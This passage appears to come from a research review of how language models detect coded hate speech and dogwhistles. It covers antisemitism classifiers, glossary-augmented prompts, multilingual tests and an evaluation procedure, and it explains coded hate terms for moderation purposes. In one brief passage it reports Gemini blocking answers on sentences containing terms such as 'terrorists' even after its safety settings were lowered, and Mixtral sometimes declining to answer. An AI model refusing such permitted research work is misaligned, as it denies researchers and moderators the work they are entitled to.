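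The researchers had Llama define 300 words from each forum and asked the experts to mark the definitions. Given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. With full instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. For Stormfront, it defined 73.5% correctly with ten posts, and most of the improvement from adding posts came with the first one.

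Posts help a detector only if they contain clues to the term's meaning. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols, and posts signed "KLASP" are unlikely to reveal that it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", however many there are. The choice of posts matters too. "Apache" can allude to a meme that mocks transgender people, but all ten posts that the researchers supplied for it were about helicopters.

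### Models that classify antisemitism

Several newer studies test whether models can tell if a whole text is antisemitic. Their material mixes coded and open hatred, so the scores don't measure only how well models recognise codes. The studies do show which mistakes models still make on real texts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets from 2019 to 2023, of which human annotators had labelled 17% antisemitic. One prompt contained no definition of antisemitism, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did best with this prompt, while Google's two Gemma 3 models flagged too many harmless tweets. Adding the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's short definition made little difference to most models and slightly lowered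 some scores. The models may already have learned this definition, since most referred to it when asked to define antisemitism.

The best F1, 0.66, came from the same Llama model with a prompt that told it to look for sarcasm, quotation and coded language, and then consider whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. The model classified every tweet 30 times, and the researchers took the majority answer. F1 was 0.09 higher than with simpler prompts that contained the same definition and its examples, so instructions on how to read a post helped more than a definition alone.

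Patel and colleagues also read 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. They attributed 28% of the errors to offensive tone, language or stereotypes, 25% to quotations and news reports, and 21% to opinions. In one tweet, the writer had mistyped "likes" as a slur. Another was about Kiké Hernández, a baseball player whose first name resembles the same slur. The models classified both tweets as antisemitic, the kind of mistake a crude keyword filter makes. Some of the other errors were less clearly the models' fault, because the annotators could look at pictures, links and replies, while the models were given only the text.

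In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on reports of incidents instead of posts. It recognised as antisemitic more than 90% of almost 9,000 short descriptions from two organisations that track antisemitism, with or without definitions in the prompt. It also made no mistakes on harmless reports about Jewish life. But GPT-4o had written those reports itself, and they described events such as Passover meals and folk dance classes, which were easy to tell from threats and vandalism.

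GPT-4o did much worse on real news. The researchers gave it definitions this time and ran it on 224 student newspaper articles, 19 of which specialists had identified as describing an antisemitic incident. It found 10 of the 19 and wrongly flagged about 27 other articles, for a precision of 27% and a recall of 53%. These figures are rough because there were so few real incidents. Even so, a platform that relied on the 90% result would have badly misjudged how the model performs on texts that nobody has selected in advance.

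The incident reports also show which kinds of knowledge a model lacks. Without definitions, GPT-4o had an F1 of 61.8% for historical antisemitic symbols and tropes, but 38.0% for bullying. Halevy and colleagues suggest that historical tropes are stable and well documented, while recognising bullying depends on the situation and the people in it. Definitions raised the score for historical tropes to 74.7%. One report described the chalked slogan "Ye was Right", which endorses antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West. The slogan itself contains no trope, so a reader has to know what West said. GPT-4o labelled it as a historical trope only when the prompt defined that category.

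The highest F1 for social media posts in these studies is 0.83, which Gemma 4, a 2026 model with 31 billion parameters, reached on German posts in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*. It had the study's codebook, so it was not working unaided. Every model received the same codebook, which makes it easier to compare generations. Gemma 3, at a similar size, had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.94. Gemma 4 had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.80, so it missed more antisemitic posts but raised far fewer false alarms. A smaller version of Gemma 4 reached an F1 of only 0.59, well below Gemma 3's 0.75, so newer models aren't always better detectors.

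These figures come from prompts that included the account's name. The researchers reasoned that a model which recognised the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly newspaper, would classify its posts as reporting antisemitism, not expressing it. Including names improved most models' scores, but the best model scored almost the same without them, with an F1 of 0.82.

The researchers collected posts by keyword, so every post in this study contained a word such as "Jude" (Jew), "Israel" or "Zion". A post that attacked Jews only as "globalists" would not have been in the sample. The score of 0.83 therefore applies to posts that name the subject, and a model may do worse when the code is the only clue.

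None of these studies tests the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest is *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, whose test on coded complaints in Chinese reviews included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek had the best F1 and Gemini the highest recall, but a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family had the highest precision. Today's most capable models would probably do better on all these tests, perhaps by a wide margin. A platform that plans to use one should run its own test, with both ordinary and coded uses of each term.

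Chatbots also need to recognise coded terms. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* that models respond less safely to prompts with coded wording than to the same prompts with explicitly toxic terms.

### Learning from use or from explanations

During training, a model could learn what a coded term means from the surrounding words in posts by people who use it, or from an article, wiki page or glossary that explains it. Mendelsohn and colleagues consider both possible for GPT-3. The model's training data probably included far-right material, as its predecessor's did, but GPT-3 may also have memorised pages that describe certain phrases as dogwhistles.

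GPT-3's results fit the second explanation quite well. It named far more of politicians' phrases, which journalists often analyse, than of the slang from online forums. But a phrase like "law and order" is also much more common than most forum slang, so GPT-3 had more chances to learn it in either way. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have done poorly on transphobic terms because it saw little text from transphobic communities, and because many of the terms are recent or appear as emojis in profiles.

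*IYKYK* provides better evidence that models can work out a meaning from use. Giving Llama ten posts greatly improved its definitions of Incels slang, although none of the prompts explained the word. The study also further trained an older, smaller model on millions of posts from the two forums. This raised the model's F1 score for judging how radical a text was by up to 5.2 percentage points. Training on Stormfront posts also improved its detection of hatred of immigrants, and training on Incels posts did the same for hatred of women.

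Developers often remove toxic text from training data to stop their models reproducing it. *IYKYK* points out that this could also leave models less able to understand extremist language. Removing forum posts while keeping newspaper articles about them would make a model more dependent on explanations of coded terms. It could describe the codes journalists have written about but would have seen few examples of people using them.

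Mendelsohn and colleagues propose an experiment that controls whether the training data contain explanations of a term. Few organisations can afford to train a large model for this purpose, but a developer who knows when a model's training data end could get a rough answer by sorting terms into three groups:

| Group of terms | What the model could have learned from |
|---|---|
| In use and publicly explained before the data end | Posts and explanations |
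| In use before the data end, but explained only later | Posts alone |
| Coined after the data end | Neither, so it has only the post in front of it |

If the model did well on coded terms that had been explained and badly on those that hadn't, it would probably depend on explanations. The developer should choose terms that were about equally common for both groups, because terms that attract an explanation tend to be the popular ones. The test would also need ordinary uses of the same terms, to catch a model that labels every use as coded.

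Models may have learned coded terms from published glossaries, among other sources. If a model recognises the Allen Institute's terms in a test without a glossary, that may only be because its training data included one. Withdrawing the glossary would not affect that model, but later models would have no new entries to learn from.

### New terms and smaller languages

A model's training data can't include a code invented after the data was collected. Becker gives the example of "Dan is not suicidal", a comment that users repeatedly leave under one influencer's posts. According to Becker, they are suggesting that if the influencer dies, it will be an assassination by a hidden Jewish power, disguised as suicide. The formula borrows from conspiracy theories about the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and Becker's team found no examples from before 2019. Because the comment contains no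 insult and doesn't mention Jews, a model without that background might well take it for an expression of concern.

A model can sometimes interpret a new term if it sees several posts that use it, as it did with the Incels slang. But someone first has to suspect the term and collect the posts, and programs that search for unknown dogwhistles did poorly when Sasse and colleagues tested them. The posts also have to contain clues to the term's meaning. The comments about Dan make sense only to readers who know the conspiracy theory, so more copies of them would not help. A glossary entry written soon after the term appears can supply the missing background.

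Models have less training data in languages with little text online, and often nobody has published an explanation of the local coded terms. A model that handles everyday Tamil well may still never have been trained on an explanation of a Tamil caste insult. Training on English text doesn't necessarily make up for this. In *IYKYK*, further training on the two forums' mostly English posts improved the detection of radical content less in French than in English.

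Knowledge of how codes work may transfer between languages better than vocabulary does. Firoozfar and colleagues tested their classification of disguises, without adapting it, on 800 coded reviews in Chinese, and it again gave all three models their best results. But Chinese is one of the best-represented languages online, and the reviews were complaints about products and services, not attacks on groups. The result is therefore weak evidence that the classification would help with hateful codes in a language such as Kikuyu, where even Meta's human reviewers used a wrong definition of "tugeges". In such languages, a compiler can add more by recording how local people use twenty current terms than by explaining another two hundred American ones.

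## Giving a language model the glossary

A platform can combine a keyword filter with a language model. When the filter finds a listed term, the platform sends the post to the model with the glossary's description of that term. The model then decides whether the writer used the coded meaning.

### One sentence from match to decision

Suppose someone posts "The globalists have controlled our banks since the Rothschilds".

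1. The filter matches "globalists" to the glossary's entry for "globalist".
2. The program fetches the entry, which gives the ordinary meaning (a supporter of worldwide planning) and the coded one (Jews).
3. The program writes a prompt containing the post, the term, both meanings, the target group and the platform's rule.
4. The model works out which meaning fits. The Rothschilds are a Jewish banking family and a fixture of antisemitic conspiracy theories, so the coded meaning fits much better.
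5. The model returns a decision and a short explanation, which a reviewer can compare with the entry.

"Globalists want lower tariffs" would match the same entry, but there the model should choose the ordinary meaning.

Liartis and colleagues' prompt follows much the same order. The model must identify the term's meaning before considering whether the post is hateful, because an earlier version tended to flag every appearance of a term. If the meaning is unclear, the model should lean towards a harmless one. It should also be lenient towards quotations, reclaimed uses and people describing themselves. The system often flagged quotations, particularly news headlines, before the team added the rule on them.

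The filter saves money, since the model reads only the posts that match, but coded posts without a listed term still get through.

### What to put in the prompt

A developer could skip the matching and paste the whole glossary into every prompt. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) tested both options with glossaries of community slang compiled by volunteer Reddit moderators. In one task, a model received a comment, one term from it and the term's definition, and decided whether the writer meant the slang sense. In the other, it received the community's full glossary and had to find every term used in its slang sense. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

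| Model | One term and its definition | Full glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 93.4 | 84.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6 | 63.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 83.8 | 70.6 |

Giving a model the full glossary makes its task harder, because it has to find the terms as well as interpret them. But a filter can find them with almost no computation. The long prompts also led models to add commentary that spoiled their output. For their main analysis, Wang and colleagues therefore matched terms first and sent the model only the relevant entries, which let one graphics processor handle 10,000 comments in about four minutes. A program then deleted any reported term that wasn't in both the comment and the glossary. The tests used small models and mostly harmless slang, so a larger model might cope better with a full glossary of hate terms.

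Adding examples to a glossary's definitions doesn't always help. When Franzese and colleagues were building their lexicon, they gave a small model the definitions of 2,503 words and asked whether each word had both an offensive and a harmless sense. With definitions alone, the model judged that 522 did. When the prompt also contained two worked examples and a quotation for each definition that had one, the number rose to 2,427, nearly all of the words. The researchers attribute this to the quotations, saying the model either overreacted to offensive ones or gave neutral ones too much weight.

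*IYKYK* reports a milder version of this problem. When models judged whether a word belonged to an extremist forum's vocabulary, example posts raised recall for most of them but lowered precision. Fuller instructions raised the best model's F1 by about 10 percentage points on both forums. Developers should probably start with clear instructions and both meanings of the term, and add example posts only if these improve results on their own data.

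### The test by Kruk and colleagues

Kruk and colleagues gave a language model glossary entries after finding that models could not reliably identify and define dogwhistles unaided. Each prompt included a general definition of a dogwhistle, one term from the glossary, its coded meaning and up to ten sentences containing the term. The model had to label each sentence as coded or not and explain why.

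The researchers tested it on 124 examples (74 informal and 50 formal) covering 13 terms. Two team members had labelled every example separately, and the team kept only those they agreed on. To reduce random errors, the researchers ran each prompt one, three or five times and kept a prediction only if it was the same every time. GPT-4 did best, with a precision of 96.2% on coded uses.

Gemini's interface blocked many answers about sentences with words such as "terrorists" and "groomers", even after the researchers lowered its safety settings, and Mixtral sometimes declined to answer. Newer models may behave differently, but developers should check how often a model refuses, because a system that treats a refusal as "not hateful" would miss some of the worst posts.

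Requiring agreement between runs raises precision and lowers recall. Suppose a model recognises a difficult coded sentence 80% of the time and wrongly flags a difficult harmless one 20% of the time. If the runs were independent, this would be the chance that all of them flag the sentence:

| Runs | Coded sentence | Harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

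In practice, repeated runs aren't independent, because a model that gets a term wrong will often get it wrong every time. Repetition removes errors due to chance but not those due to a wrong description.

### From 100,000 matches to 16,550 examples

The researchers then applied the method, with three runs of GPT-4, to over 100,000 posts and speech excerpts drawn at random from about seven million that contained a listed term. GPT-4 consistently labeled 16,550 of them as coded, roughly one in six, and these became the Silent Signals dataset.

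In the small test, the three-run method had a precision of 95.7%. When the team checked 400 of the new examples by hand, precision was 85.3%. It rose to 89.4% if they also counted as correct the examples that used a term in a coded sense missing from the glossary.

Part of the fall was predictable, because the test covered 13 terms while the dataset covers 298, and because the team had removed the few test examples its members disagreed about, which are likely to be hard for a model too. The test score was also imprecise because there were so few examples. If 50 of 52 flags were correct, the score would be 96.2%, and one more false alarm would lower it to 94.3%.

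Coded uses may also have been rarer among the real matches than in the test. Suppose a model catches 80% of coded uses and wrongly flags 4% of ordinary ones. In 1,000 matches, its precision would depend on how many are coded:

| Coded uses in 1,000 matches | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 160 | 32 | 83% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. A platform that adds a very common word to its glossary should therefore expect many more false alarms, even with a model checking each match.

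Most of the remaining errors were referential or unintentional uses. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims abroad feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. GPT-4 marked this as coded, though McKinney was criticising prejudice against Muslims. Kruk and colleagues contrast it with what they consider an intentional dogwhistle, a 2003 speech in which Senator Robert Byrd warned that terrorists were lying in wait to attack Americans at home. But Byrd's sentence also makes sense when read literally. A stricter reader would reject some of the examples the team accepted, which would lower precision below 85.3%.

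The glossary's entry for "terrorist" also omits its newer use against liberals, so GPT-4 could correctly identify a hostile coded use even though the entry lists the wrong target. Developers can reduce such errors by adding the label "coded, but not in the listed sense". The compiler could then review posts with that label and update the entry.

The researchers acknowledge that increasing precision lowered recall, but they checked only examples that GPT-4 had accepted, so nobody knows how many coded uses the method missed. The other 83,000 or so matches must include some, so a developer shouldn't train a classifier on them as if they were all harmless.

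### Detection in English, French and Greek

Liartis and colleagues measured what a vocabulary adds to a model that already looks for hate speech. Their system has two routes:

- **With the vocabulary.** A program looks for listed terms, and the model decides whether each one is hateful in context, using the description.
- **Without the vocabulary.** The model reads the text with a definition of hate speech and a list of identity characteristics, and decides whether the text attacks anyone because of them.

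The system flags a text if either route does. If both do, the model merges the two explanations into one.

The test set had 1,600 tweets: 600 in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek. Three people labelled each tweet "yes", "unsure" or "no", and the team used the majority label. Agreement between the labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. The team compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with two small open models of 8 billion parameters each, one for English and French and the other for Greek.

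| Language and model | Model alone: precision | Recall | F1 | Both routes: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| English, small model | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French, small model | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
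| Greek, small model | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Used alone, the vocabulary approach had a precision of at least 0.81 but a recall of only 0.29 to 0.36. It can usefully supplement the model, but not replace it.

The percentages represent fairly small numbers of tweets. About 300 of the English tweets were hateful, and with the vocabulary Claude caught roughly 40 more of them and raised about six more false alarms. The vocabulary gave the small English model about 12 more correct flags and 19 more false alarms, so its F1 didn't change. The small model gained most in French, where it had missed nearly half of the hateful tweets without the vocabulary.

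The 18 people who labelled the tweets also rated the system's explanations on a five-point scale. For content, Claude's explanations averaged 4.24 in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek, and the small models' explanations scored slightly lower. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and wordiness, and some raters said the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The raters did not score explanations that the model wrote without the vocabulary, so the scores can't show whether the vocabulary's descriptions improved the explanations.

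### How much of the gain came from the vocabulary?

Adding a second route can't lower recall when the system flags everything that either route flags. Almost any second detector would have raised recall, and asking the same model twice might have too. Precision hardly fell for Claude or for the small French model, which does count in the vocabulary's favour.

The comparison also put the model working alone at a disadvantage. Its prompt excluded slurs from hate speech unless they were directed at a person or group, but the team's own definition covers terms that are derogatory in themselves, even when the writer isn't aiming them at a member of the group. The vocabulary route was therefore bound to find some tweets that the model alone was instructed to ignore.

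Liartis and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing a stronger prompt that told the model to look for inherently derogatory terms. They report that it did slightly better than the original prompt but still worse than the combined system. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how much of Claude's improvement in English, from 0.84 to 0.90, a better prompt alone would have achieved.

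Claude had also written the descriptions, using Wiktionary's definitions. Some of the benefit may have come from prompting the model to consider a particular word, not from giving it new information.

The result also depends on how borderline tweets are handled. The team recalculated the scores in three other ways: leaving these tweets out, counting them as harmless, and counting them as hateful. The table shows how many points the vocabulary added to the F1 score, which is given on a scale from 0 to 100.

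| Language and model | Majority view | Borderline left out | Borderline harmless | Borderline hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | +6 | +3 | −2 | +7 |
| English, small model | 0 | −1 | −2 | +3 |
| French, Claude | +2 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| French, small model | +14 | +13 | +11 | +14 |
| Greek, Claude | +2 | −1 | −2 | +3 |
| Greek, small model | +4 | +2 | −2 | +8 |

Liartis and colleagues write that the combined system consistently beats its parts, with the small English model as the only exception. This holds for the majority labels, but with the other labels the vocabulary lowered F1 in six cases. Outside French, many of the flags it added were on tweets that people disagreed about. A platform that wants to leave doubtful posts alone would gain little from the vocabulary or get worse results with it.

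Liartis and colleagues argue that such averages understate the vocabulary's value because large models already recognize the common slurs that dominate most datasets, while the vocabulary should help most with rare and new terms. This is plausible and fits the French results, where the weaker model gained far more than Claude. But they did not report results for rare terms separately, so the argument remains untested.

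The study also doesn't show how much a glossary of dogwhistles would help, because its vocabularies consist mainly of terms that are derogatory in at least one sense. A few dogwhistles qualify, and the team's prompt for building the lists gave "welfare queen" as an example to include. Models are generally better at recognising slurs than codes, so descriptions of dogwhistles could well help more than the study's vocabularies did. They could also cause more false alarms, since the ordinary meanings are so common. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from February 2025, and current models may already have much of the information that the vocabulary supplied.

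### Teaching the model how codes work

Instead of glossary entries, a prompt can contain Firoozfar and colleagues' classification of 11 general methods of disguising language, such as altered spelling, similar sounds, emojis and giving an existing word a new meaning. The table shows the average F1 for deciding whether a post contains any coded language.

| Texts and model | No classification | Best of four older ones | New classification |
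|---|---|---|---|
| English posts, GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| English posts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| English posts, DeepSeek V4 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Chinese reviews, GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Chinese reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Chinese reviews, DeepSeek V4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

A model can perform worse with an incomplete classification than with none. GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 on the English posts with two of the older classifications, slightly lower than without one. The new classification also made the models flag more words. When GPT-5.4 had to identify the coded expression itself, recall rose from 0.48 to 0.62, but precision fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for initial screening and not for automatic enforcement.

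GPT-5.4's recall rose by 37 percentage points for codes with a fixed decoding rule, such as numbers that stand for letters. It rose by only 15 points, from 56% to 71%, for the codes most like dogwhistles, which are existing words and signs with a new conventional meaning. An explanation of how words acquire new meanings doesn't identify the meaning a particular word has acquired.

A classification could help a model notice an unlisted code, and a glossary could then supply the meaning if it lists the term in another form. No study described here compares the two on the same posts.

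### Looking up terms when a post arrives

In several studies from 2026, a system could look up background information for each post. Cui and colleagues trained a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, to run a web search when a term might have a new meaning. They tested the result, called SeTox, on 490 toxic and 134 harmless sentences, all containing new expressions.

| System | Toxic sentences caught | Terms the untrained model knew | Terms it did not know |
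|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| SeTox | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |

The biggest improvement came on unfamiliar terms. But the researchers had also trained SeTox on 1,595 examples, including 484 sentences with terms from their own lexicon, so search alone can't explain the improvement. The test also favoured a system that searches, because the lexicon contains only terms whose toxic meaning a web search reveals. For other codes, a search might return only the ordinary meaning and lead the model to classify a toxic sentence as harmless.

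Search results change from day to day, so a platform that relies on them should save the text the model retrieved in case a user appeals.

Other systems search a prepared collection. *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge base of Chinese slang and cultural references for judging memes. Its example is a picture of plush toys labelled "vegetable dog", slang for an unskilled person. The program describes the picture in words, retrieves the entries closest in meaning, and has a model weigh a harmful and a harmless interpretation. This kind of search can find an entry even if the post spells the term differently, but it can also return entries that merely resemble the post.

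Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* that retrieved background facts may distract a model when a comment depends on tone, as in "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that". They sort comments first and add background only to those that refer to a hidden target. Exact matching partly avoids this problem because a post without a listed term gets no glossary entry.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes retrieving earlier decisions instead of definitions. Moderators maintain a library of labelled cases. When a new post arrives, each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote for its label, and no language model makes the final judgement. A glossary's dated examples of coded and ordinary use could serve as the first cases in such a library. The paper also warns that small changes in a policy's wording can alter a language model's decisions on the same content. Rewording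 glossary descriptions probably has the same effect, so developers should retest a system after editing them.

### Measuring a glossary's value on your own posts

A platform can test with fairly little effort whether a glossary improves its own system. The procedure suggested below is meant to avoid the weaknesses of the studies above.

1. **Choose the posts.** Take a random sample of recent posts that contain a listed term, with a limit for each term so that common words don't crowd out rare ones. Take a second sample without listed terms, to estimate how much coded hate the glossary misses altogether.
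2. **Label them.** Have trained readers, including people from the targeted groups, judge each post in its thread without seeing the model's answer. They should mark quotations and reclaimed uses separately, and be able to answer "can't tell".
3. **Run the same model with different prompts.** Each prompt should produce one final decision, so that no version benefits from having two chances to flag a post.

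| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Rule only | The post and the platform's rule |
| Term pointed out | The same, plus the matched term and a request to work out its meaning |
| Full entry | The same, plus the glossary's description |

4. **Compare the decisions post by post.** The difference between the last two prompts is the value of the description itself. The difference between the first two is the value of drawing attention to the word, which a bare word list could do.

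Suppose that on 600 matching posts, adding the description corrects 40 of the model's mistakes and introduces 15 new ones. McNemar's test, which Firoozfar and colleagues used to compare their prompts, looks only at the posts where the two versions differ in correctness:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the description made no difference, so this improvement is probably real. With 12 corrections and 8 new mistakes, the result would be 0.8, and the platform would need more posts before drawing a conclusion. The test assumes that posts are independent, but posts with the same term often share the same error. If 30 of the 40 corrections involve a single word, the platform has learned that one entry is useful but little about the others.

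The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. If most of the 15 new errors involve posts condemning the term, the platform may prefer the version without the description, or revise the description and test it on fresh posts. Results should also be reported separately for each target group, for rare terms, and for terms coined after the model's training data ends. This would test the argument that glossaries matter most for unfamiliar words.

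To measure the effect on the whole platform, the developer has to weight each term by its actual frequency, because the limit in step 1 overrepresents rare terms. The test is worth repeating whenever the platform changes its model. If a new model interprets a term equally well without the description, the developer can drop it from the prompt but keep it for the people who review decisions and appeals.
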